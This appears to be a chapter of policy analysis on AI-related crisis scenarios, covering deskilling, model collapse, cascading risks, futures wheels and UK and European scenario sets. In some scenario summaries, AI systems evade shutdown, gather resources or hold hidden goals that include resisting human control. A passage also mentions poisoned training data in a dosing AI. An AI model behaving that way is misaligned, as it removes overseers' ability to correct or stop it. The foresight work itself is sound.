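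Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. This elasticity probably varies by profession. Doctors have to pass exams and can be sued, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because AI gives good answers. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false in biology, where AlphaFold has predicted protein structures that any researcher can use. When Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that produces its own knowledge, some knowledge always survives, but it can still shrink a great deal if AI is an imperfect substitute for human learning.

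People have long raised false alarms about the loss of knowledge and skill. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi take such failed predictions as a reason for caution about similar predictions for AI, but they also note that writing stores the results of reasoning, while AI can do some of the reasoning itself.

### Fewer questions in public

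Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and anyone can read the answers. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which Kallel and El Louadi describe, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The decline has continued since. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar finding for Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

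This matches the model's prediction of what should happen first, but it doesn't prove that knowledge is shrinking. A programmer who once posted a question may now discuss it in a company chat, which outsiders can't count. If most of the questions no longer being posted had been asked before, little has been lost. There is a real loss when someone solves a new problem with a chatbot's help and nobody else hears of it.

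A better test would be whether AI's answers get worse in fields where people have stopped posting. Kallel and El Louadi consider this decline the model's most distinctive prediction, and so far there is no evidence that it has happened across society.

### Machine-made text in the record

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that generative models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on their own output, first losing the rare cases in their original training data. They called this model collapse.

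For example, suppose adults' heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A program estimates the curve from 100 people by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes their heights most probable. This method measures the spread around the sample's average, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true average is. Its estimate of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is therefore 1% too low on average.

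The program then generates 100 heights from its curve, and a second program learns only from those. Each generation loses another 1% of the expected variance, which doesn't look like a serious mistake, but after 100 generations only 0.99^100, or about 37%, is left. (A few lucky runs raise that average. In a typical run, only about 13% is left.) At 37%, the standard deviation is about 6 cm. If the average is still 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm falls from about one in 44 to about one in 2,000.

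The usual reply is that the original data can be kept. Suppose each program learns from the original 100 heights and all the heights generated since. The first estimate loses 1% of the expected variance, the second a quarter of 1%, and the third a ninth of 1%, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. After 100 generations, about 98% of the variance is left, and it never falls much below that.

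Archives of human writing are a convincing way to preserve knowledge that people have already recorded, provided someone maintains them and can tell human writing from machine-made text. They don't help with new knowledge. An archive that stops in 2022 has nothing about a disease that appears in 2026, and if people discuss that disease mainly with chatbots, there may be little new human writing to add.

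People can also spread AI errors without anyone training a model on them. In what Singh calls "soft recursion," an invented claim gets into an article or blog, other people repeat it, and later models learn it from them. The Mississippi court order that cited a nonexistent precedent could have started such a chain. Fast updating may make this worse. Using a theoretical model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) that an AI that pools people's beliefs can't reliably improve their learning if it updates too quickly, while systems trained on a single topic or community can.

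### Writing a scenario with no triggering event

Loss of knowledge is a chronic risk, so a scenario about it has no clear starting point, such as the first patient in a pandemic scenario. A hospital's results may improve every year because its AI is improving, even while its doctors slowly lose a skill. Players who see only those results have no reason to act.

A writer can work around this by adding a second event that takes the AI away. Suppose a hospital has to read 480 scans a day. Before it had AI, it employed 20 doctors who read 24 each. With AI, 12 doctors read 40 each. Then a fault at the supplier stops the AI service for three days.

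| Hospital | Scans each doctor reads without AI | Total per day | Unread after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors, in practice | 24 | 480 | 0 |
| 12 doctors, in practice | 24 | 288 | 576 |
| 12 doctors, out of practice | 18 | 216 | 792 |

In this invented case, most of the backlog comes from having fewer doctors, and lost skill accounts for only 216 of the 792 unread scans. Someone who saw only the total might blame all of it on the doctors' training. Real outages are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a change to a system or a run of difficult cases can cause both the disruption and the poor performance. It proposes introducing AI to teams in a random order and testing their work without AI over time.

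In an exercise, the organisers can run the same outage twice, set once in 2027 and once in 2037. They keep the number of doctors and scans the same, so any difference in the results comes from what the doctors can still do. They could count unread scans and also include scans with known tumours to see how many the doctors find, since doctors under pressure may keep up their speed but miss more tumours.

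The players also need decisions to make before the outage, while everything seems fine. The hospital's managers might choose how many doctors to keep, whether trainees must read scans unaided, and whether to switch the AI off one day a month for practice. During the outage they can postpone routine scans, call in retired doctors or send patients to another hospital, though sending patients away won't help if that hospital rents the same AI.

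The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice days without AI are a sufficient safeguard. The doctors in the study regularly worked without AI, and their results on those days fell. If the fall was real, a hospital that holds practice days would also have to test its doctors on them.

A scenario needs different events to show other losses. To show that people have stopped recording what they learn, a writer could have a town's flood pumps fail because of a fault that engineers elsewhere fixed a year earlier with a chatbot's help but never wrote up. To show that the record itself has degraded, the writer could have the town's engineers find three manuals that agree on how to restart the pumps because all three were copied from the same faulty AI summary.

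## Crises that set off other crises

An inventory lists each crisis separately, and planners often estimate the likelihood of each one on its own. If one crisis makes another more likely, those separate estimates understate the chance of facing both.

Suppose crisis A has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, and crisis B has a 2% chance whether or not A happens. The chance of both is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. If A instead raises B's chance to 10%, the chance of both is 0.5%, five times as high. B's overall chance rises only from 2% to 2.4%, because A is rare. An official who looked only at B's overall chance would see little reason to worry.

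A second crisis tends to do more damage because the first has already used up staff, money and patience. *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, identified 40 future risks and judged that many would be manageable alone but could become catastrophic if several occurred together. A hospital may have enough nurses for an epidemic and enough fuel for a week of power cuts, but it would need more of both if the power failed during the epidemic.

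AI can strengthen the link between two crises without making the first more common. For example, forged videos of soldiers sealing off a city might raise the chance that a disease outbreak leads to widespread rioting from 10% to 20%. If the chance of an outbreak is 5%, the chance of both then doubles from 0.5% to 1%. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) treats technology in roughly this way, as a modifier that changes the conditions of a crisis and not as a kind of crisis.

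A cascade is a sequence in which one crisis triggers or worsens the next. Possible cascades are hard to find, mainly because there are so many pairs of crises to consider. The 153 crises in the Finnish inventory form 11,628 pairs, and in each pair either crisis might set off the other.

### A causal map from AI to catastrophe

A causal map is a diagram whose arrows show which conditions or crises make others more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew one to show how the AI of 2022 and the years soon after could contribute to existential catastrophe. The intermediate factors that AI affects are cybersecurity, social media, and the relations of states with each other, with companies and with their citizens. The sources of catastrophe include nuclear weapons, engineered or natural disease, environmental collapse, unaligned AI and a permanent repressive regime. The map separately lists general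 risk factors, such as poor political decisions and resources diverted from other dangers.

The colour of each arrow shows what kind of influence it represents:

| Influence | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned AI; diverted resources |
| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear weapons; disease |
| Deliberate misuse | AI | Disease; social media |
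| Emissions from training AI | AI | Environmental collapse |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Permanent repressive regime |
| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Poor political decisions |
| Changed collective behaviour | Social media | Poor political decisions; disease; environmental collapse |

One path starts with the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies design it to hold users' attention, and posts that make people angry or afraid do this well, so false claims about a vaccine reach more people. Some of them refuse the vaccine, and disease spreads. This can lead to a pandemic even if nobody intends one and the software is no more capable than it was in 2022.

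The map doesn't show how strong each arrow is. In the earlier vaccine example, the outbreak grew only when uptake fell by ten percentage points. If recommendation software lowers uptake by a tenth of a percentage point, the drop will seldom matter, but the map would show the same arrow in both cases.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen attempt a rough comparison by counting connections. They conclude that AI's effect on relations between states deserves particular attention because it bears on five of their six sources of catastrophe, while its effect on relations between states and citizens bears on only one. They call such conclusions highly uncertain. Counting connections also has the same weakness as counting the entries in an inventory.

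The map has no arrows from one source of catastrophe to another. It can show that AI might contribute to both a pandemic and a nuclear war, but not that the pandemic might help cause the war.

### Links from a survey and from a model

The World Economic Forum surveys people about which other risks each risk could trigger, and maps the links from their answers. In 2026, inequality was the most connected risk. The 33 risks have 1,056 possible links, counting each direction separately. That is far more than any one researcher could judge well, so it makes sense to ask a large and varied group.

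But a strong link on this map means that many respondents thought of it, not necessarily that the effect is large. People readily connect war with refugees because they have seen it happen. Few will think of a link between AI's effect on junior engineers' training and a flood twenty years later, even though that link could be strong. The survey is therefore more useful for finding links to study than for calculating the chance that two crises will occur together.

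*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a Stanford University study, starts with five written scenarios that run to 2075: climate disaster, world war, runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms, and a long boom that ends in collapse. It translates these into curves for 19 indicators, such as economic output and trade, and then combines the shocks.

In the model, the world recovers within 25 years from any single catastrophe, even a very severe one. If several occur close together around the middle of the period, a long depression follows, with no visible recovery within 25 years. If the catastrophes also make each other modestly worse, three to five are enough to put humanity on a path towards extinction.

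The final outcome of a chain of crises depends heavily on how much people assume the crises worsen each other. In an invented example, five crises that each cut remaining output by 10% would together cut it by 41%. If the first cut were still 10% but each later cut were 1.5 times the percentage of the one before, the total would be 81%. The whole difference comes from the assumed multiplier.

The size of the shocks in the Stanford model is also an assumption. A "high" shock changes an indicator's growth rate by 50%, which usually means slower growth rather than a decline. An economy that would have grown by 3% a year grows by 1.5%, so after 25 years it is 45% larger instead of 109% larger. That is a serious loss, but much milder than most people would expect from a world war. The model also doesn't count deaths, and its "path towards extinction" is a steep economic decline, which people could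 survive. The model provides good evidence that interactions can matter more than the size of any single shock, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many catastrophes humanity can withstand.

### Futures wheels

A group that wants to explore links without a model can use a futures wheel. Participants write an event in the middle of a sheet and ask what would happen next. They write the answers around it as first consequences, then ask the same question about each one to get second consequences. They usually stop after a third round.

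A week-long power cut might close laboratories. Doctors then couldn't get test results, and an outbreak could spread for a week before anyone identified it. The power cut might also close polling stations and lead to a disputed election. A planner who had classed the power cut as an infrastructure problem might not have thought of either outcome.

The Joint Research Centre began its exercise with ten short stories about possible futures. In workshops with more than 60 participants, it explored what might follow from developments in these stories. Each chain of events led from an initial event through two knock-on effects to a final risk or opportunity. The study describes 44 developments that could lead to its 40 risks. It sorts the risks into ten clusters, including erosion of democracy, a lawless society and disrupted supply chains.

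The replacement of natural food by synthetic food appears in three clusters. It could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, damage mental health in farming regions by putting people out of work, and leave food production to a few companies whose failure would interrupt supplies. Anyone compiling an inventory with only one entry for synthetic food would have to choose among these effects.

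In a separate survey, 92 people judged how serious the risks were, and three of the 40 were rated as potentially existential by themselves: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and humans losing power. These ratings cover the severity of the risks at the ends of the chains, but not how likely each chain is to reach its end. That likelihood falls quickly with each step. If each step follows half the time, the third consequence in a chain follows the original event only one time in eight, though a wheel drawn on paper gives it as much space as the first.

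### An experiment with AI agents

Filling in a wheel takes a long time, so researchers have tested whether AI can do it. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared wheels filled in by AI agents with wheels filled in by people for four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that finds providers for people who want to end their lives.

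Six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each worked through three rounds without seeing the others' answers. The researchers gave each copy a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, because more than 90% of the final consequences were negative in a pilot without these attitudes. They ran the process 30 times for each use, then had AI models pick out the risks and remove duplicates.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 members of the public filled in similar wheels alone, though 36 of these 84 people could ask an AI for suggestions. Separate panels of 170 and 120 experts then rated the risks that the agents and the people had identified, without knowing which came from whom. Seven senior specialists rated both sets of risks for the three newer uses.

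| Source | Distinct risks for each use |
|---|---|
| AI agents, average run | 27 to 47 |
| Experts without AI | 7 to 17 |
| Public without AI | 14 to 20 |
| Experts with AI | 23 to 32 |
| Public with AI | 13 to 23 |

The expert panel judged 93% of the risks the agents identified to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. The senior specialists put the share at about 75%. For risks identified by people working without AI, the share was between 12% and 43%, except for those the experts identified for the assisted-dying app, which were all judged systemic. The raters found the risks identified by people less original but more likely and more severe.

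The gap in systemic risks is probably smaller than it looks. The agents' instructions for the last round defined a systemic consequence based on EU rules, and the raters saw a definition drawn from the same rules. The agents also used sweeping terms, such as "widespread social unrest and instability", which sound systemic whether or not a chatbot could cause what they describe. One specialist doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse.

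The agents also produced almost no environmental consequences, although environmental disaster is one of the largest categories in most inventories. The specialists added 19 risks. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would ever hear of it. None of the risks the agents listed for the toy mentions this possibility, which is specific enough for an exercise to test.

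Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents to widen the search and people to judge the results. That seems sensible for a first draft of a futures wheel, though their experiment used consumer products, not pandemics or wars. People who see the AI's list first may also spend the session correcting it and never think of the child and the toy.

### Cyberattacks as a link

An attack on a power grid or a payment system can cause several other crises at once. It can close polling stations and the laboratories that track an epidemic, keep judges from opening their case files, and stop the wage payments that people need to buy food. Infrastructure failure is therefore relevant to all the crises discussed so far, although most inventories list it separately.

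On Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map, cybersecurity affects existential risk only through relations between states, for example when one government gains an advantage in attacking another's networks. They accept that it has other effects but don't think those are large enough to count as existential risk factors. That may be right for extinction, but in a crisis that overwhelms one country's hospitals or courts, the direct effects of cyberattacks matter at least as much as those on relations between states.

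Cyberattacks also differ from floods in that someone chooses when they happen. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that shuts down a region's power for a few days. If the timing were random, an attack would begin in the week of an annual election about once in 2,600 years. But an attacker who wants to disrupt the vote will wait for that week, which raises the frequency to once in 50 years. A planner who multiplied the likelihood of an attack by the likelihood that a given week is election week would underestimate the risk by a factor of 52.

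The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2026 that the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help was growing quickly. Such tests usually use simulated networks, whereas a real power company may have equipment cut off from the internet and staff who notice the intrusion. Still, many hospitals and water companies run old software and have few security staff, so the results are a good reason to expect more successful attacks on them.

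Some attacks do harm without shutting computers down. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research on an AI system that recommends drug doses, in which corrupting 8% of the training data changed the dose by more than 75% for half the patients. A hospital attacked this way might first notice an unexplained rise in deaths. AI also helps defenders, since it can monitor a whole network for signs of intrusion. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is disputed, though Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen find the case for attackers persuasive.

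Planners can weaken the link between two crises even if they can't prevent the first. Paper ballots did this in Westchester County when the scanners failed. In the example at the start of this section, reducing the chance of B after A from 10% back to 2% would cut the chance that both happen by four-fifths, even if A remained just as likely.

### Harm that accumulates

Some cascades may have no obvious first event. In 2025 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted the usual accounts of AI catastrophe, where a powerful system suddenly takes over, with one where many smaller harms build up. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises her "perfect storm" scenario, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

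None of these would destroy a society by itself. In Kasirzadeh's account, they gradually wear down the economic and political systems that help it recover, until a series of further shocks causes an irreversible collapse. In the earlier example, the chance of crisis A might stay at 5% a year while the chance that it leads to B rises from 10% to 40% over two decades. The chance of both in a year would rise from 0.5% to 2%, and nobody could say in which year the danger began. The final trigger might be the kind of bank failure the country had survived before.

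Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and a similar one by Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would respond. Both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks people who lose their jobs or their say in decisions are more likely to organise than to stay passive. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI.

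He identifies other processes that could change the course of events. Early technical choices can become hard to reverse, as railway gauges did. The United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently, so harm may build up faster in some places than in others. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, and others may come to resent being guided by machines.

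Expectations can also set off a crisis. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička argues that expecting a decisive advance in AI could likewise cause an upheaval before the advance happens, or even if it never does. He calls this a "social singularity". A group at the Ottawa workshop had a similar worry about exaggerated announcements of superintelligence.

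The objection is a good one and applies to most of the maps and models above, which have many arrows for how things get worse and few for how people might stop them. But resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to hold back a revolt. Resistance can also become a crisis itself if it leads to violence. Kasirzadeh's scenario could still happen if some people resist, as long as the response is slower or weaker than the harm.

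Jedlička doesn't say how likely any of these responses is, and he admits that he hasn't turned them into a procedure for writing scenarios. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. A quiet decade would therefore fit both accounts, and nobody could tell from it whether society was adapting or losing its ability to recover.

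## Building a set of scenarios from the categories

Six crises can combine with one another and with different assumptions about AI in thousands of ways. A planning team has time to write perhaps five or ten scenarios in useful detail, so it needs a way to choose which combinations to develop.

One way to build a set of scenarios is morphological analysis. The team names the factors it is uncertain about, gives each a few possible outcomes, lists every combination and removes the contradictory ones. The organisers of the Ottawa workshop chose five of 30 possible futures in a similar way. The UK's Government Office for Science used morphological analysis in 2023 and 2026.

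### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) sets out the first version, which the office prepared quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 uncertainties about AI, such as whether systems will learn to improve themselves. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose direction is unknown:

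- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and who can use it
- how safe it is
- how widely people and businesses use it
- how well countries cooperate

For each of five questions, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On ownership, for example, either large technology companies control access to AI, or start-ups and open-source developers run their own systems. The office admits that allowing only two outcomes is an unrealistic simplification, but it kept the list short. Two outcomes for each of the five questions give 32 combinations.

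The team then checked every pair of outcomes for combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Each rejected pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three questions can have any answer. Thirteen combinations remained, and a vote among the experts helped to pick five that were diverse and interesting. After that, the team wrote full stories and put back the detail that the two-way questions had left out.

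The consistency check removes futures that make little sense. The vote removed eight more that had passed the check. In a vote like that, people can reject a future simply because it is dull, even though it could still happen.

The team also deliberately left two things out of the scenarios. It left out new UK government policies so that officials can test their own against the scenarios, and it left out any largely favourable future because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. These are reasonable choices for a stress test, but an official who read all five scenarios might conclude that AI is bound to turn out badly, which the office says it doesn't mean.

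### Why checking pairs saves work

For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science used six critical uncertainties and scored each from 1 to 5. A full list would have 15,625 (5^6) combinations, which would take one person about 260 hours to read at a minute each.

Checking pairs is far quicker. Six factors form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of scores, so checking all 375 would take a little over six hours at the same pace. If the team decides that AI can't replace large numbers of workers in a country that uses it narrowly and under tight limits, that removes 625 full combinations, since each of the other four factors can take any of five scores. These figures only show the size of the task, because the office doesn't say how many combinations or pairs it examined in 2026.

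Checking pairs of outcomes instead of whole combinations saves more work as the number of factors grows. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides the future of AI into 14 factors with three or four outcomes each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations but only about a thousand pairs. For the UK team's five two-way questions in 2023, checking pairs saves no work, because there are 40 pairs of outcomes and only 32 combinations.

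Checking factors in pairs can miss contradictions that involve three factors. A town considering new flood pumps, a new hospital wing and a tax cut might be able to afford any two but not all three. Every pair would pass the check, so the impossible combination would stay on the list.

### The five scenarios of 2026

The scores in the table mark the plausible range for 2030 and don't run from bad to good. A 1 for capability still means AI well beyond today's, and a 5 for job losses means AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them.

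| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(The office's story for Slow Burn gives it a 3 for access, but an annex gives it a 2.)

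In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all software but still can't match skilled people at open-ended work, and a fall in the AI market weakens the economy for a while. Hostile states send AI agents to talk to voters before elections, but cyber defences mostly keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download and modify are nearly as good as the best private ones, so both firms and criminals get cheap AI. Operators also sometimes lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

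In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay in charge of most tasks and many new jobs appear. Dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards. But many workers' skills weaken, and they struggle when the AI fails. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate the market and employers replace staff with it. British unemployment rises to recession levels, while much of the profit goes abroad.

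In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and the United States and China are in an arms race. The leading AI picked up hidden goals during training, including resisting human control. Its operators have let it run critical systems and dismiss the warning signs.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. These pairings help officials see how much depends on things other than AI capability.

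The set also has gaps. AI is extremely capable in only one scenario, where it is insecure and countries don't cooperate. The set is therefore little help to someone who wants to know how very advanced, well-controlled AI would affect the courts or the job market. It also has no scenario in which AI is highly capable but little used, though the office accepts that laws, restricted access or public attitudes could bring this about.

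### What changed after three years

The office updated the set because AI had become much more capable, investment and use had grown quickly, and international politics had shifted. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system that cost far less to train than Western ones.

The critical uncertainties changed less than the scenarios did. The main change is that the office separated job losses from AI adoption after feedback from reviewers. A single score for both would not show that a country can use AI almost everywhere and still have few layoffs, as in the Augmented Growth scenario.

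| 2026 scenario | Nearest 2023 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Adoption cut from 2 to 1, the lowest plausible level; AI stays useful even though progress slows |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | Capability cut from 3 to 1; more about the opportunities |
| Augmented Growth | None | New, to balance risks with opportunities |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
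| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge | Safety cut from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |

The office raised adoption in Transformation Economy because many firms would have to use AI before it could cause widespread job losses. A consistency check should catch this kind of mismatch, but the first version had passed one. The office also merged another 2023 scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, into Take-Off because the two overlapped.

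Adding Augmented Growth is the biggest improvement. Officials could use the 2023 set to test whether a plan would survive various kinds of trouble, but not whether it would make good use of a boom.

### Five futures with two endings each

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the same method between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, removing those that were mostly causes or effects of the others. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how much AI can do by itself. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations.

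The centre explains why it excluded some of the 512 combinations. It assumed, for instance, that the United States and China wouldn't enter a full AI arms race unless AI was already speeding up AI research. It describes four such exclusions, which together would leave 210 combinations. After that, the centre narrowed the set mostly by grouping similar futures and deciding which ones a policymaker most needed to see.

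One exclusion involves three factors and removes too much. The centre ruled out scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead, unless they also include an international agreement on AI safety. It defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and it calls the American lead narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. But a Chinese company two years ahead of everyone would fit both definitions, so the rule also removes that future.

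The centre also excluded scenarios in which powerful, freely available models exist without large-scale misuse. It thought this combination was consistent and might well occur, but left it out because misuse matters more to policymakers. Although that may be sensible, the finished set can't be evidence that releasing such models leads to misuse.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five futures, each with two endings: a plateau in AI's abilities, domination by a few companies, international diplomacy, an arms race and a take-off. In the plateau, a leading company bets everything on one huge training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and people spend the next few years learning to use the AI they already have. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Researchers then remove its safeguards,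 and ransomware cripples shops, delivery networks and local governments. Because the two endings share a beginning, readers can see how much depends on whether the training run succeeds.

The British and European sets resemble each other, and both include a slowdown and a take-off. But the teams worked in similar ways and consulted some of the same people, so the resemblance isn't strong evidence that they have covered the important possibilities. At least two of the experts who commented on the centre's scenarios also advised on the UK's 2026 set. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote up the Ottawa workshop, were in the centre's group too.

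### Worlds and crises

Most of these scenarios describe worlds in which crises may occur. A hospital director reading Transformation Economy learns that unemployment is high and AI is everywhere, but not what will go wrong in her hospital or when.

Other exercises start from the crisis. Mengesha and colleagues chose four threats: AI-assisted biological attacks or accidents, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat, they asked three questions with two possible answers each, then looked for scenarios to fit the eight combinations of answers. For biology, they asked whether somebody intends the outcome, whether that person or organization has the authority to use the technology, and whether access to it is concentrated or widespread. They chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and when several fitted the same combination, they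 preferred the more severe ones. Their aim was to work out what capabilities governments would need.

A crisis scenario also needs a setting. If an AI warning system reports a missile attack that isn't happening, the outcome depends largely on who checks it. In Slow Burn, people remain involved in most military uses of AI, so an officer may have the chance to question the report. In Take-Off, automated decisions leave much less time for that. In a first comparison of their crises with the UK's five worlds, Mengesha and colleagues found that every crisis could happen in at least two of the worlds. Most of the crises fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so the collection may be less useful to an official who expects slow progress.

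### When two things change at once

In its Global Risk Report, the UN combines worlds with crises. It took the ten risks that were most connected to others in its survey and wrote four scenarios, each with a different quality of international cooperation and a different main crisis:

| Outcome | Joint action | Main crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Lacking | Natural hazards |
| Status quo | Uncoordinated | Global disinformation attack |
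| Progress | Improved | New pandemic |
| Breakthrough | Strong | Acute global cyber incident |

Each crisis appears with only one level of cooperation, so readers can't tell whether the cooperation or the crisis made the difference to the outcome. For example, a diplomat who notices that the world does much better in Breakthrough than in Breakdown may conclude that countries should work together. But the cyber incident in Breakthrough may also do less damage than the series of natural disasters in Breakdown, since engineers can usually restore a network faster than builders can replace a city.

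The UN also ran the scenarios through a computer model of 188 countries. The model adds detail but can't separate the two causes, because the team had already decided which variables each scenario would affect and by how much.

The UN could have made a fair comparison with four scenarios: a pandemic with weak cooperation, the same pandemic with strong cooperation, and a matching pair for the cyber incident, though readers would then have seen two kinds of crisis instead of four. The UN's design makes sense if the aim is to show diplomats how varied the threats are, but it can't support any claim about how much cooperation helps.

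### A worked example with 48 cells

The same method works with the six crises discussed so far. A planner could ask three questions about each:

- Does somebody intend it?
- Does it arrive suddenly or build up over years?
- Once the crisis has overwhelmed institutions, do they recover (the response holds) or not (it fails)?

Two answers to each question give eight versions of each crisis, or 48 cells in all.

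Some of the cells are contradictory. An election fails around a particular date, even if trust has been fading for years, so the planner can remove the four slow versions of a failed election. The planner can also remove the four sudden versions of lost knowledge, because a skill takes years to disappear even if an outage reveals the loss in a day. That leaves 40 cells. The planner should write down the definitions, because someone who counts a fire in the national archive as a loss of knowledge would keep the sudden versions.

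A planner who goes on to remove everything that sounds unlikely can easily repeat the mistake that British planners made before COVID-19. For example, a deliberate pandemic that builds up over years is hard to imagine, since most attackers want quick results, but it isn't contradictory.

Forty scenarios are still too many. Suppose the planner wants six, one for each crisis, that differ as much as possible. A simple measure is to take every pair of scenarios and count how many of the three questions they answer differently. Six scenarios form 15 pairs. If three scenarios answer a question one way and three the other way, nine of the pairs differ on it, and no other split does better. The highest possible total for three questions is therefore 27, and this set reaches it:

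| Crisis | Intended? | Speed | Response | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Yes | Sudden | Fails | A terrorist releases a pathogen designed with AI, and contact tracing collapses |
| Failed election | Yes | Sudden | Holds | Forged recordings lead the losers to reject the result, but a hand recount persuades them |
| War | No | Sudden | Fails | An AI system reports an attack that isn't happening, and a president fires back |
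| Breakdown of law | Yes | Slow | Holds | An agency punishes its critics with automated fines until appeals swamp the courts, and a new law cancels the fines |
| Misallocated supplies | No | Slow | Holds | Hospitals share software that gives care to the wrong patients, and an audit finds the fault |
| Loss of knowledge | No | Slow | Fails | Doctors stop learning to read scans, and nobody is left to teach them when the AI fails |

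Many other sets also reach 27. Mengesha and colleagues preferred the more severe scenario, which is a reasonable way to break a tie. That is why the pandemic here is an attack and not, for example, a drug-resistant infection that spreads over twenty years.

A ministry could use these six to test whether a plan works in very different kinds of crisis. They have the same weakness as the UN's four, however, because each crisis appears only once. To learn how much good contact tracing helps, the planner would have to write a second pandemic scenario that is identical to the first until the tracing succeeds. In a tabletop exercise, the writers can leave the third question open, since the players' decisions will determine whether the response works.

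The table also lists each crisis separately. A writer who wants one crisis to worsen another could set the disputed election in the third month of the pandemic, when many poll workers are ill and a recount is harder to organise.

### Fifteen scenarios, twelve about terrorism

A few years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to work out what the country's emergency services should be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

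This is an example of selection bias, in which the choice of cases distorts the conclusions people draw from them. Suppose an official rates each possible purchase by the number of scenarios in which it would help. Equipment useful only against terrorists can score as high as 12, but equipment useful in all the other scenarios can score at most 3, even if storms and epidemics kill far more people. The ranking would be wrong even if all 15 scenarios were realistic.

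The measure from the worked example would have shown the imbalance. Fifteen scenarios form 105 pairs. With 12 deliberate crises and three unintended ones, only 36 of those pairs differ on whether the crisis was intended, compared with 56 if the split were eight and seven.

A balanced set can still be biased, because the planner first chooses the questions and the list of crises. The six scenarios in the table are as varied as three questions allow, but they don't include a flood or a drought, so an official who relied on them would undervalue pumps. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their approach makes bias visible but doesn't remove it, and that another team would have chosen differently.

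Weighting every scenario equally is also a judgement about likelihood, even if nobody intends it as one. Half the scenarios in the table describe deliberate crises, so an official who weights them equally treats deliberate crises as half of the problem. She could give accidents more weight if she thinks they are more common. But then she has to estimate how common they are, and planners use scenarios largely because they can't agree on such estimates.

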